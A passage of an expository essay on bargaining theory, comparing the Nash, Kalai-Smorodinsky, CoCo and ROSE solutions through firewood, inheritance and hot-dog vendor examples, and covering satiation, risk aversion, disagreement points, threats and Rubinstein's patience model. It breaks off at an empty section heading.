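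B's fraction of its maximum possible utility also rises as its exponent falls, from 50% at a = 1 to 79% at a = 0.1. Measured in units of firewood, B's influence shrinks, because it loses more than 40 of its 50 units. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether firewood matters for its own sake or for what it does for people.

### A party that wants only 10 units

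The choice is clearest when B's preference has a hard cap. Suppose B values its first 10 units equally and has no use for more. If B gets y units, for any y up to 10, the product of gains is proportional to y(100 − y), which rises until y reaches 50. The Nash solution therefore gives B all 10 units and leaves A with 90. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, y/10 must equal (100 − y)/100, so B gets 9.1 units and both parties get 91% of their maximum.

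Under the Nash solution, A gets nine times as much of the resource as B. But B seems to have no grounds for complaint, because it could not improve on the outcome even if it decided the division alone. Its power on the Görlach-Motz measure is therefore 1, the same as a local dictator's. We can learn little from the implied weights, because a weighted sum of 0-to-1 utilities selects this division whenever B's weight is more than a tenth of A's.

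B's complaint is easier to see under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. B gets 0.9 units less than it wants, a 9% shortfall, so that A can have about 1% more.

The conclusion that B has lost nothing depends on two assumptions. First, B does not care what A does with the other 90 units. If A's trade in firewood polluted the air around B's cabin, B would care about every unit. Second, B cannot exchange spare firewood for something else it wants. If it could, its preference for firewood would have no cap. Such exchanges can also work against the insatiable party, which may give up influence in one situation to gain it in another.

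A higher cap makes the rules diverge much more:

| Most that B wants | Units to B, Nash | Units to B, Kalai-Smorodinsky | Units to B, sum of 0-to-1 utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 60 | 50 | 37.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 50 | 47.4 | 90 |

A cap above 50 doesn't change the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution always gives B less than half, but B's share rises with B's cap. B therefore has a reason to pretend to be insatiable, and the solution is open to the objection that people should not get more for having expensive tastes. A capped party does best when the sum is maximized. If B's cap is 90, each unit is worth 1/90 to B and only 1/100 to A, so B gets 90 units and A, the insatiable party, gets 10.

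If a party wants exactly 50 units and no more, the utilities, and therefore the divisions, are the same as under the first section's regulation against holding more than 50. But a party that wants only 50 units has all it wants under the Nash solution, while a party limited to 50 by law may want more. The utilities after the law takes effect don't reflect this difference.

### The slug and the galaxy

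Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule of the same kind as the 0-to-1 sum in the LessWrong post *Gains from trade*. He wanted a rule that a powerful party would accept. His example is a galactic republic that meets a slug owning at most one leaf. He argues that if we put both utilities on some abstract common scale, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production will go towards satisfying the slug.

Armstrong's remedy, the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, scales each party's utility by what the other party has to offer it. A party's utility is 0 if there is no deal and 1 if it controls all of the other party's decisions, and the parties maximise the sum. The republic could gain only a leaf, so setting that gain to 1 multiplies its utility by an enormous factor. The slug could gain a galaxy, so the same step divides its utility by an enormous factor. The republic's preferences therefore dominate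 the sum, as Armstrong intended.

Armstrong accepts that this rule, like any that maximises a sum, can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. The sum cannot be below 0, because the parties can always choose no deal, and nobody can get more than 1, so nobody can fall below −1. A party can therefore lose at most as much as it could have gained. Armstrong argues that a party that knows nothing about its future partners is as likely to gain from such deals as to lose, and that the winner gains more than the loser loses.

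In the comments, Wei Dai tested the rule on satiable and insatiable preferences. Alice and Bob own one unit of a resource each. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values his first unit as Alice does, further units at a ninth of that rate, and nothing beyond 1.9 units. Bob could gain at most 0.1 in utility, so the rule multiplies his utility by 10. Between 1 and 1.9 units, Bob now gains utility at a rate of 10/9 per unit, while Alice loses only 1 per unit. Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1.

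Alice has lost 90% of what she owned to someone who barely wanted it. Under the Nash solution, both would have kept what they had, because no transfer benefits them both.

Armstrong agreed with the calculation but attributed the result to Bob's low maximum gain, and said diminishing returns mattered only because they kept that gain low. He changed the example so that Alice's utility jumps to 2 when she reaches 1.05 units. A small transfer then gives Alice her entire possible gain, and she finishes with 1.05 units and Bob with 0.95. The caps of 60 and 90 support his explanation. After rescaling, every party can gain one unit of utility, and a party that needs relatively few units of the resource to do so gets them ahead of everybody else.

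In another of Dai's examples, Alice and Carol both have linear utility, and Alice owns very slightly more. Alice has slightly less to gain from controlling Carol than Carol has from controlling her, so Alice's utility gets the larger multiplier and she receives everything. If Carol had owned slightly more, she would have received everything instead. Armstrong answered that this is true of any sum of utilities on a straight frontier, and that straight stretches would be short with complex real-world values.

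That may be so, but the reply does not help Alice in Dai's first example, where a modest curvature in Bob's utility function ruins her. Other commenters doubted the argument about unknown partners, because most parties roughly know where they stand relative to their likely trading partners. One pointed out that people would change their preferences to attract transfers.

### Caution has the same curve

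When B's utility is √y, B is indifferent between 25 loads of firewood for certain and a coin toss for all 100. A, whose utility is linear, would be indifferent at 50. B's indifference at 25 may mean that the first 25 loads do as much for B as the next 75, or that B values every load equally but dislikes gambling. The utility function and the division are the same in both cases.

Economists mostly know the result as one about risk aversion. Grech and Tejada (2018), in *Divide the dollar and conquer more*, call an early version by Alvin Roth (1979) a cornerstone. Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler gave the standard statement in 1981, and Rausser and Simon repeat it. If a more risk-averse bargainer replaces a less risk-averse one, the opponent gets more under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. "More risk-averse" means that the new bargainer's utility function is an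 increasing, strictly concave function of the old bargainer's, so it flattens more.

If each utility function is scaled to 0 at disagreement and 1 at the party's largest gain, the more concave function is higher everywhere in between. A more risk-averse party therefore needs fewer units to reach any given fraction of its maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which equalises these fractions, gives it fewer. For the Nash solution, suppose a party becomes more risk-averse and its utility changes from v to φ(v), where φ is concave and φ(0) = 0. The slope of a concave function at any point is less than its average slope up to that point, so φ′(v) < φ(v)/v. Giving up a little of the resource therefore lowers φ(v) by a smaller percentage than it lowers v, and the Nash solution takes more from the party that loses the smaller percentage.

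Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it puzzling that when two risk-averse people bargain over a dollar, their attitudes to risk determine who gets more, even though they settle on a fixed division that involves no risk. Roth's explanation was "strategic risk", meaning that neither party knows what the other will do, so each faces some chance that the talks fail. Volij and Winter object that the model does not include these probabilities.

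If both people love risk, the Nash solution is a coin toss for the whole dollar. Making one of them love risk even more doesn't change that solution, even though the outcome is now random.

The same reasoning limits what A can gain from insatiability. If B's utility is linear, A does no better when each unit is worth more to it than the one before than when every unit is worth the same. Suppose A's utility is x². Both parties then prefer some lottery for the whole resource to any fixed division that gives each of them something, and the Nash solution gives each a 50% chance of winning. A expects 50 units, the same as with linear utility, rather than the two thirds of the resource that putting 2 in place of 1 in the earlier calculation would suggest.

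### Separating the two

Volij and Winter separate caution from satiation by using the economist Menahem Yaari's (1987) theory of choice, in which utility is proportional to money and cautious people discount probabilities. For example, someone might treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Like B, that person would accept 25 units in place of a coin toss for 100, but they value every unit equally.

With two risk-averse parties of this kind, the Nash solution is an equal split, no matter how risk-averse each one is. Lotteries offer them nothing that a fixed division cannot match, and each party's utility from a fixed division is the amount it receives. When both parties love risk, the outcome is again a lottery, and the party that loves risk more gets less. Volij and Winter attribute this to the "equality mindedness" of the Nash solution. When a party comes to enjoy the lottery more, its utility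 from the lottery rises, and the solution "taxes" that party for the benefit of the other.

*The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* uses a more general theory in which people can be cautious in two ways: their utility can flatten, and they can discount probabilities. In a large class of problems, a player does better when the opponent's utility becomes more concave, but worse when the opponent discounts probabilities more.

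If B gets a third of the firewood because a few loads are enough to heat a cabin, an arbitrator can defend the division by saying that A has more use for the rest. It's much harder to justify giving B less merely because B would dislike a gamble that nobody is proposing. The standard theorem covers both cases, and the arbitrator can't tell from the utility numbers alone which one applies.

Caution about gambles matters again when refusing an offer is itself a gamble. In a game studied by Volij and Winter, the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a fixed chance that the talks collapse. Somebody who squares every probability values a chance p of getting x units at xp². This ranks prospects in the same order as √x × p, so in this game the person behaves exactly like someone with a square-root utility function. If the chance of collapse after each refusal is very small,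 this person gets about a third of the resource against a party that neither discounts probabilities nor values extra units less as it gets more.

### When caution pays

The 1981 theorem concerns divisions that are themselves free of risk. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that its conclusion can reverse when an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement. The others then have to compensate a cautious party for taking part.

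In one example, B owns 16 units and can stake them on a venture that needs A's skill. The venture yields 100 units with probability 1/2; otherwise it yields nothing and B loses its stake. A risks nothing, and the two bargain over B's share of the 100. If B's utility is linear, its expected gain is half its share, minus 16, and the Nash solution gives it 66 units. If B's utility from y units is √y, the 16 units are worth 4, and its expected gain is half the square root of its share, minus 4. B now needs more than 64 units to take part, and the Nash solution gives it 81.

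A cautious party may even prefer to bargain over an uncertain amount. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* reports a theoretical result of this kind for a party who pays the other a fixed sum and keeps the rest. When future earnings are uncertain, an extra unit of earnings can be worth more to that party on average, which makes it more willing to hold out for a better deal.

The Nash solution can produce the same effect. Suppose B pays A a fixed sum out of the total and keeps the rest, y. A's utility is linear and B's is √y. If the total is 100 for certain, A gets 66.7 and B's utility is 5.8. If the total is 50 or 150 with equal probability, B must be able to pay even in the bad case, and the solution lowers the payment to 45. B's expected utility rises to 6.2, although B now bears all the risk.

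The theorem can also fail for divisions without risk if we model the bargaining itself. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that risk aversion may raise a bargainer's payoff when the parties alternate offers and discount the future, even if they have full information and maximise expected utility.

In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies two people who could produce something together but do not know how cautious the other is. Both demand more than half of the output, and they produce nothing until one concedes. Each would rather the other concede first, but waiting wastes output. In equilibrium, more cautious people concede earlier.

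Whether this benefits their opponents depends on who bargains with whom. If all bargainers come from a single population and some become more cautious, people who are less cautious than they are do better, as the theorem suggests. If members of one population always bargain with members of another, such as buyers with sellers, Osborne finds that buyers do worse when sellers become more cautious. A cautious seller will keep waiting only if the buyer is quite likely to concede soon, so in equilibrium buyers concede faster. Within a single population, the same change makes the people one might meet concede faster. When the parties can choose their opening demands, a bold person may even gain by passing for a cautious one.

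Rausser and Simon show that the Nash solution depends on a party's aversion to risks over outcomes worse than the agreement, but not on its aversion to risks among better outcomes. They construct utility functions for a party that desperately wants an agreement but hardly cares which one. In one of these, B gets 90% of its maximum utility from the first 10 units and the remaining 10% evenly from the other 90.

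Suppose this B bargains with A, whose utility is √x. Once B has 10 units, it is as insatiable as the firewood seller, since every further unit is worth the same to it. A is satiable, and more cautious than B about any gamble that leaves at least 10 units. Still, the Nash solution gives A 90 units and B 10. An eleventh unit would raise B's gain by about 0.1% and lower A's by about 0.6%, while losing the tenth would lower B's gain by 10%. B's desire for the other 90 units doesn't increase its share, because the first 10 already provide most of what it could gain from a deal.

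## Little to lose: how the outcome of failure sets the terms

B's desperation would matter much less if B could get 10 units elsewhere when talks with A failed. A deal would then add only what B receives beyond those 10 units, and B values each additional unit equally. A's utility is still the square root of its share x, so the product of gains is proportional to √x × (90 − x), which is largest when x is 30. The Nash solution would therefore give B 70 units instead of 10, and A 30 instead of 90. This change comes entirely from B's fallback, the utility it gets at the disagreement point, since both parties' preferences are the same as before.

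The effect is easiest to calculate when both parties have linear utility. If A receives x of the 100 units, the product of gains is

(x − d_A) × (100 − x − d_B).

The two factors always add up to 100 − d_A − d_B, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its fallback plus half of whatever remains:

x = (100 + d_A − d_B)/2.

With no fallback on either side, A gets 50. If A alone has a fallback of 40 units, A gets 70, and if B also has a fallback of 40, A gets 50 again. Under the formula, A's share depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, so A gains as much when B's fallback falls by 40 as when its own rises by 40. For example, if failure would leave A with nothing and make B lose 40 units, A also gets 70.

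Under the weighted Nash solution, party A gets its fallback plus a fraction p of what remains after both sides' fallbacks are subtracted from the total, where p is A's assigned weight. If p is 2/3, A gains only a third of a unit when its own fallback rises by one unit, but two thirds of a unit when the other side's fallback falls by one unit.

Fallbacks matter more in larger groups. If ten people divide the 100 units and one of them has a fallback of 40, that person gets 40 plus a tenth of the remaining 60, or 46 units. The others get 6 each, instead of the 10 they would get if no one had a fallback.

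### Outside resources and unusual values

A party can have a strong fallback because it has something else to live on, such as savings or another buyer, or because it doesn't much mind failure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that the disagreement point affects the result in two ways. An agreement is a candidate only if no party prefers failure to it, and a party that would gain little from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. Both effects depend on utilities, so they are the same whether the fallback is strong because of the party's savings or because of its values.

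Suppose ten siblings inherit a wood and must agree on what fraction t of it to fell. Nine of them want to fell as much as possible, and each gets utility t. The tenth, A, wants to leave it standing and gets 1 − t. If they can't agree, the state will take the wood and turn it into a nature reserve. The nine would each get utility −1 from this, because they think it much worse than owning an untouched wood, which gives them 0. A hardly cares who owns the trees and would get 0.9.

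The nine would accept any plan, but A would accept only plans that fell at most 10% of the wood, so every agreement acceptable to all is close to A's ideal. The Nash solution is to fell nothing, because felling the first 1% would raise the gain of each of the nine by 1% but cut A's gain, which starts at only 0.1, by 10%.

If A dreaded losing the wood as much as the others do, and also valued failure at −1, the Nash solution would be to fell the whole wood. A would still have the same opinion about felling trees and be outnumbered nine to one. In the original case, the Görlach-Motz measure gives A a power of 1 and each of the other siblings 0, because the wood would remain standing even if one of the nine adopted A's view.

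Each party can veto the agreements it likes less than failure. People who regard failure as a disaster rule out almost nothing, so whoever regards it as tolerable sets the limits. That person is likely to have unusual values. The effect would be just as strong if failure meant that everyone died and one party did not object.

The case for compensating someone is stronger when they have outside resources. If A gives up another offer worth 40 units to make a deal, a share below 40 would leave A poorer for having cooperated. A sibling who is content with a nature reserve gives up no resource by agreeing, but would still be worse off by their own values if the others felled half the wood. Protecting people from that was a reason to give everyone a veto.

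### Threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory from cases where the outcome of failure is fixed to cases where the parties can influence it. Each party first announces a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail. Knowing both threats, each then demands a level of utility. If the two demands are jointly feasible, both parties get what they demanded. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

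The second stage has too many equilibria, because a party that expects the other to insist on 30 units can do no better than demand 70, and the same reasoning supports other splits. Nash's remedy was to blur the edge of the feasible set. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes a version in which each party's payoff is its demand multiplied by a function h, which falls gradually as the demands move outside the feasible set. If failure is worth 0 to both, the pair of demands that maximises a₁ × a₂ × h is an equilibrium, since with a₂ held fixed the same a₁ also maximises party 1's payoff, a₁ × h. As h falls more steeply at the edge, this pair approaches the feasible pair with the largest product of gains, the Nash solution.

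In the first stage, each party therefore chooses the threat that will lead to the best Nash solution for itself. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* defines the threat-game disagreement point as the equilibrium of these choices and notes that, in Nash's two-party model, this equilibrium exists and is unique. The disagreement point can differ from what the parties would do if they expected no deal.

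For example, A and B can produce 100 units together. If they fail to agree, A, who lives upstream, can divert the river. A would lose 10 units by doing so, and B would lose 50. B can sue, in which case B would lose 5 units and A would lose 15. The table lists the utilities of A and B after failure.

| | B does nothing | B sues |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 0, 0 | −15, −5 |
| A diverts the river | −10, −50 | −25, −55 |

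If bargaining actually failed, both would do nothing, because each hostile act harms the person who commits it. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, they would get 50 units each. The value of a threat, however, depends on how it changes the difference between the fallbacks. Threatening to divert the river moves the difference 40 units in A's favour, and threatening to sue moves it 10 units in B's favour, so both make their threats. The disagreement point becomes (−25, −55), and the formula gives A 65 units and B 35. A therefore gains 15 units from the two threats, even though neither is carried out.

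A threat that would harm both sides equally has no effect here. When utilities are curved, A's threat helps A if the harm to B, as a fraction of B's gain from the deal, is larger than the harm to A, as a fraction of A's gain.

People who care about more things are easier to threaten. If diverting the river also killed the fish, and B minded this as much as losing another 20 units, A's share would rise from 65 to 75. Caring about the fish would leave B with 10 fewer units, even though the fish were never in danger.

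The model assumes that a party will carry out its threat even when doing so hurts itself, which requires some form of commitment. An arbitrator who uses the model also faces John Rawls's objection that an advantage in making threats is no basis for a fair division.

### When there is no real failure

An arbitrator who combines preferences into one objective may have nobody actually negotiating, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face this problem because the parties in their model are moral theories that one person finds plausible. They list several possible disagreement points:

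- Something fixed independently of the parties' utilities, such as doing nothing.
- The lowest utility each party could get, either from any available option or from any option on the Pareto frontier.
- The random dictator point, which is the expected utility of letting one party, drawn with probability equal to its weight, choose alone.

In the case of the siblings, suppose the state has no claim to the wood. If the disagreement point is to do nothing, the wood remains standing, because A already has the best possible outcome and will accept no change. If a logging contract were already in force and doing nothing meant felling every tree, the nine would be the ones who could get what they wanted by refusing any change.

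With each party's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the siblings cut down 90% of the wood. They do the same with the random dictator point, because the nine expect a utility of 0.9 from the draw, A expects 0.1, and cutting down 90% is the only plan that gives everybody at least that much. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that these two disagreement points always select the same outcome when two parties have opposite preferences over two options and can randomise between them.

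The choice between these two points matters when the frontier is curved. The next table gives the Nash solution for each disagreement point in the earlier firewood example, where A's utility is linear and B's is the square root of its share.

| Disagreement point | Units to A | Units to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's worst outcome (no firewood) | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| The same, after adding an option that costs A 40 units | 53.3 | 46.7 |
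| Random dictator point, equal weights | 63.1 | 36.9 |
| Status quo in which A has 40 units and B none | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| Status quo in which B has 40 units and A none | 31.9 | 68.1 |

The second row shows a weakness of using worst outcomes: an option that nobody wants lowers A's share by 13 units, as if B had made a threat. Counting only options on the Pareto frontier prevents this particular effect, because an option that hurts A and helps nobody is never on the frontier. In the last row, B is satiable and gains from a secure fallback of 40 loads. It bargains only over further loads, each of which it values almost equally, so it gets nearly the 70 units it would have got with linear utility.

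Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, bases a solution on the random dictator point. If the parties fail to agree, a fair coin toss picks one of them to decide alone, but that party must not hurt the other for no benefit. Neither party will accept an agreement that gives them less than they expect from this lottery, so all such agreements can be ruled out. The remaining agreements have their own random dictator point, which rules out more of them, and repeating the step leaves a single agreement. In the firewood example, that agreement gives A about 63 units.

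Using a random dictator as the disagreement point disadvantages people with modest wishes, even though each side is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose B wants only 10 of the 100 units. As dictator, B would take 10 and leave A with 90, while A would take all 100. A therefore expects 95 units because it gets at least 90 whoever is chosen, and B expects 5. The only agreement that gives both at least what they expect leaves B with half of what it wants. When the disagreement point was zero for both, the Nash solution gave B all 10.

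### The CoCo value

Nash's threat model becomes simpler when the parties can pay each other and value money linearly. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that the main bargaining and arbitration rules then all give the same result, called the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value.

Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Their daily profits in dollars are:

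| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn $400 between them. The largest possible total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport.

To find the CoCo value, one splits each pair of profits into their average and each vendor's deviation from it. The averages form a game in which the vendors have identical interests, so they choose the best cell and get $340 each. The deviations form a zero-sum game, in which both go to the beach and vendor 1 wins $100 from vendor 2. Adding the two results gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240. To reach this split, vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160 to work at the airport.

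The zero-sum game is Nash's choice of threats in another form, because each vendor tries to maximise their own fallback minus the other's. Here the threats are the same as what the vendors would do anyway, but this isn't true in general. The result also depends on the vendors being able to pay each other. If they could only toss a coin for the beach, the Nash solution would give them $420 and $140.

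According to Kalai and Kalai, the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. First, the outcome must be Pareto optimal. Second, a vendor who earns more than the other in every cell must end up with more. Third, adding a constant to a vendor's profits must add the same constant to that vendor's result. Fourth, adding a strategy that merely mixes existing ones must change nothing. Fifth, a vendor must never lose by gaining a strategy.

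A series of posts by Diffractor on the forum LessWrong extends the rule to parties who have no money to exchange. The method starts from a point on the Pareto frontier and uses the weights implied there as exchange rates between the parties' utilities. The point is a solution if the CoCo value calculated at those rates is that same point. Harsanyi reached the extended rule by another route in 1963, and in an ordinary bargaining problem it gives the Nash solution.

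### Paying for weapons

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects that the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent ways of hurting others. Someone who acquires an option they don't care about, but which the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. If vendor 2 had a button that cost vendor 1 $1,000, the CoCo value would change from $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2 to −$60 and $740, so vendor 1 would hand over the whole day's profit and another $60.

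Diffractor traces this to the axiom that an additional strategy never hurts its owner. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, since any sensible opponent will swerve. If we give that driver a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving. It might also be reasonable to pay someone who, through no choice of their own, could only harm us, but that does not make it reasonable to pay someone who could leave us alone.

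The post suggests a fallback that each party would want to carry out. The parties agree on a plan for failure, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, that nobody could do better by abandoning alone. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The parties then maximise the total and split the gain over the fallback equally. In the dispute over the river, the only such plan is for both to do nothing, so A and B get 50 units each and their threats gain them nothing.

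Often there are many such plans, and the post gives no principled way to choose one. This happens even with vendor 2's button. Pressing it costs vendor 2 nothing, so planning to press it with any probability is an equilibrium, and vendor 2's payment could be based on a result anywhere between $240 and $740. If pressing the button cost even a cent, no equilibrium would include it. With more than two parties, one also has to decide whether the people outside a coalition would work together or separately.

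One commenter argued that such threats are not absurd, because parties can choose their policies in advance, and a driver in Chicken may do best with a policy of going straight if talks fail. The same commenter noted that an equilibrium fallback gives parties a reason to change their own preferences before the talks, until hurting the other side really is their best response. The commenter did not consider this a strong argument, because none of these schemes rewards honesty anyway. Another suggestion in the comments was to use whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. This can't be observed if the parties always agree, so one would need a record of past failures, which is easier to find for wage disputes than for a single decision about a shared objective.

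One reader of the series doubted that there was a problem to solve. The reader argued that people find the threats ugly partly because they care about the victims, a concern their utility functions should already include, and partly because they imagine the collapse of moral agreements they have already reached. That may explain the reaction, but it doesn't remove the incentive to build the button.

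### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed "random-order surplus extraction" (ROSE), a rule under which such a button is worth nothing. One party has the initiative and commits to an action, assuming the other will respond selfishly. It then pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest combined payoff instead. The other party may propose a still better joint plan and keep whatever that adds. A party's ROSE value is the average of its payoffs when it has the initiative and when the other does.

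If vendor 1 has the initiative, it takes the beach. Vendor 2 would earn $100 at the beach and $80 at the airport, so vendor 1 can pay it $20 to go to the airport and keep $580. If vendor 2 has the initiative, it also takes the beach, and vendor 1 would earn $300 by joining it. If vendor 1 went to the airport, the total would be $440, so vendor 2 could guarantee vendor 1 its $300 and keep $140. Vendor 1 instead proposes the plan worth $680, with itself at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, gives vendor 2 the $140 and keeps $540. Averaged over the two cases, vendor 1 gets $560 and vendor 2 gets $120.

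Vendor 2 therefore gets half of what it got under the CoCo value. Going to the beach costs vendor 1 $300 but earns vendor 2 only $20 more than going to the airport, and vendor 2 gets little credit for that harm under the ROSE value. The $1,000 button makes no difference, because pressing it lowers vendor 1's profit by the same amount whatever vendor 1 does, so it doesn't make vendor 1 any cheaper to persuade.

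In a bargaining problem without payments, the disagreement point affects the ROSE solution only by limiting how much each party can demand before the other walks away. The table shows A's share of 100 units when utilities are linear and neither party can receive less than zero from an agreement.

| If they fail to agree | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
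| A has 40 units and B has nothing | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A has nothing and B loses 40 units | 70 | 58 | 50 |

Under ROSE, A thus gains from having an alternative to agreement but not from B's fear of failure. Every ROSE solution is also at least as good for both parties as the random dictator point, where each dictator must leave the other at least as well off as walking away would. But ROSE shares that point's drawback. If B wants only 10 units and both would get nothing from failure, B gets 5.

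Threats that depend on the victim's response can still benefit whoever makes them. If A can make every response disastrous for B except the one A wants, B is easier to persuade. Diffractor's defence is that the payment is proportional to what A gains from the threat rather than how much it would hurt B. Someone who could make $10 by causing $100 of damage would get at most about $10 for holding back. One commenter saw nothing wrong with this, since a person who has found a way to make $10 can fairly expect to be paid for giving it up.

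Another commenter described a baker who has made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker has no use for the loaf, so the ROSE value gives the baker about a cent, even if the ingredients cost $1. The baker could solve this by agreeing on a price before baking. But the example shows how hard it is to define a threat by utilities alone. Throwing away a loaf that a customer wants is like pressing a button that hurts the customer, in that each is bad for the customer and no loss to the person doing it. To treat the two acts differently, a rule has to take into account what the customer was entitled to at the start.

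Diffractor first extended the rule to larger groups by treating coalitions as single players, but this left some people with less than they could have secured on their own. Averaging over every possible order in which individuals take the initiative avoids this problem.

Without money, there can be several ROSE solutions, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over that choice, as often as necessary, with less at stake each time. A commenter replied that one obstinate party could still threaten to wreck everything over the last small difference. Diffractor conceded that nobody can rule this out, but said the others can at least ensure that the obstinate party doesn't gain from it.

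## Stubbornness: patience, commitment and values that allow no trade

A party may refuse to give way because it can wait longer than the others, because it has bound itself in advance not to accept less than it demands, or because its values make any lesser outcome worthless to it. Its opponents see the same refusal in each case, but what the party gains by refusing depends on the reason.

Values are part of a party's utility function, so they affect the Nash solution. The solution leaves out patience and earlier commitments because it compares only the possible agreements, not how the parties reach them. Working out how patience and commitments affect the agreement requires a model of the talks.

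### Patience

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model in 1982. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) compares its procedure to haggling in a street market. A proposes a division of the 100 units, and B either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes a counterproposal. The two take turns in this way, without limit, until one accepts. Delay makes every share worth less. Suppose a unit in the next round is worth 0.95 of a unit now to A, but only 0.90 to B. These values are their discount factors, δ_A and δ_B, and A is more patient because δ_A is higher.

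Either party could announce that it will wait for ever, but the model rules out threats that the party would not want to carry out when the time came. That restriction is enough to determine the division. A can never get more than 100 units. So if B refuses the opening offer, A will accept 95 in the second round, because even 100 units in the third round would be worth only 95 to it then. B can therefore count on at least 5 units in the second round, which are worth 4.5 now, and will refuse any opening offer below that, so A can get at most 95.5. With that limit, A will accept 90.7 in the second round, so B can count on 9.3 units, worth 8.3 now, and A's limit falls to 91.7.

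The same reasoning gives A a minimum. B can hope for no more than 100 in the second round, worth 90 now, so B will accept any opening offer above 90, and A can count on 10. Repeating the step raises A's minimum to 18.6. If we keep going, the maximum and the minimum meet at

A's share = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B) = 0.10/0.145 ≈ 0.69.

A proposes 69 units for itself and 31 for B, and B accepts at once. B could get 34.5 units in the next round by refusing, but they are worth only 31 to B now. A's patience wins it the larger share even though neither party waits, because both know that a delay would hurt B more.

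A small part of A's advantage comes from going first. If B made the opening offer, A would get 65.5 units. A party's discount rate, r, is the rate at which its utility from a given share shrinks over time. It is about 0.051 per round for A and 0.105 for B. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and A's share approaches r_B/(r_A + r_B), or about 67 units. The weighted Nash solution gives the same division if each party's weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate.

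This follows from comparing the division A would propose with the one B would propose. Moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's utility by δ_A and divides B's by δ_B. If we raise each party's utility to the power 1/r before multiplying, these changes cancel, so both proposals have the same weighted product. The division with the largest weighted product lies between them, and both proposals converge to it as the rounds get shorter.

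This seems to show that the weight p measures patience, but Binmore and colleagues warn against pushing that interpretation too far. Many combinations of utility function and discount factor describe the same attitude to time. If B's utility is its share y and its discount factor is 0.90, B makes the same choices between earlier and later shares as someone with a utility of y^0.49 and a discount factor of 0.95. In the second description, the parties are equally patient, and A gets 67 units under the ordinary Nash solution because B's utility flattens as its share grows. We can't tell from these choices alone whether B is impatient or satiable.

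### Where patience loses its value

Patience helps A only if the parties settle to avoid delay. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare this motive with the fear that the talks will collapse. If the only drawback of refusing an offer is a small risk of collapse, as in Volij and Winter's game, the outcome approaches the ordinary Nash solution, with collapse as the disagreement point, as that risk shrinks towards zero.

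If the parties are impatient and also face a risk that talks break down, each party's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + r), where r is its discount rate and λ is the rate at which talks break down. If λ is ten times B's discount rate and a breakdown leaves both with nothing, A gets 51 units instead of 67.

The form of the cost matters too. Rubinstein also considered parties who lose a fixed amount in each round instead of a percentage. If a round costs A 1 unit and B 2 units, A gets all 100 by going first. If the costs are the other way round, A gets 1 unit. A slight difference in stamina then decides everything, and when the costs are equal, the model allows many divisions, some of them only after a delay. (A strong fallback also works differently here: the ability to leave for 40 units gains A nothing, because staying is worth more.)

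With three parties, patience may not determine the shares. In an example by Avner Shaked, three people take turns to propose a division, and the other two must both accept it. If a unit in the next round is worth at least half a unit now, any division can result. When everyone expects a particular division, anybody who asks for more than their expected share changes the expectations, so that one of the others can reject the proposal and then get everything. That prospect keeps all three to the original division, whatever it was. If we assume that people ignore the history of the talks, only one division is possible. When a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 units now, the three get 37, 33 and 30 percent, in the order in which they propose.

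An arbitrator has little reason to give patient parties more weight. Binmore and colleagues write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. If the arbitrator is combining preferences into an objective and nobody is actually waiting, the parties have no delay to fear. Weighting them by patience would then give almost everything to someone who didn't care whether a result came today or in a century.

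### Tying one's own hands

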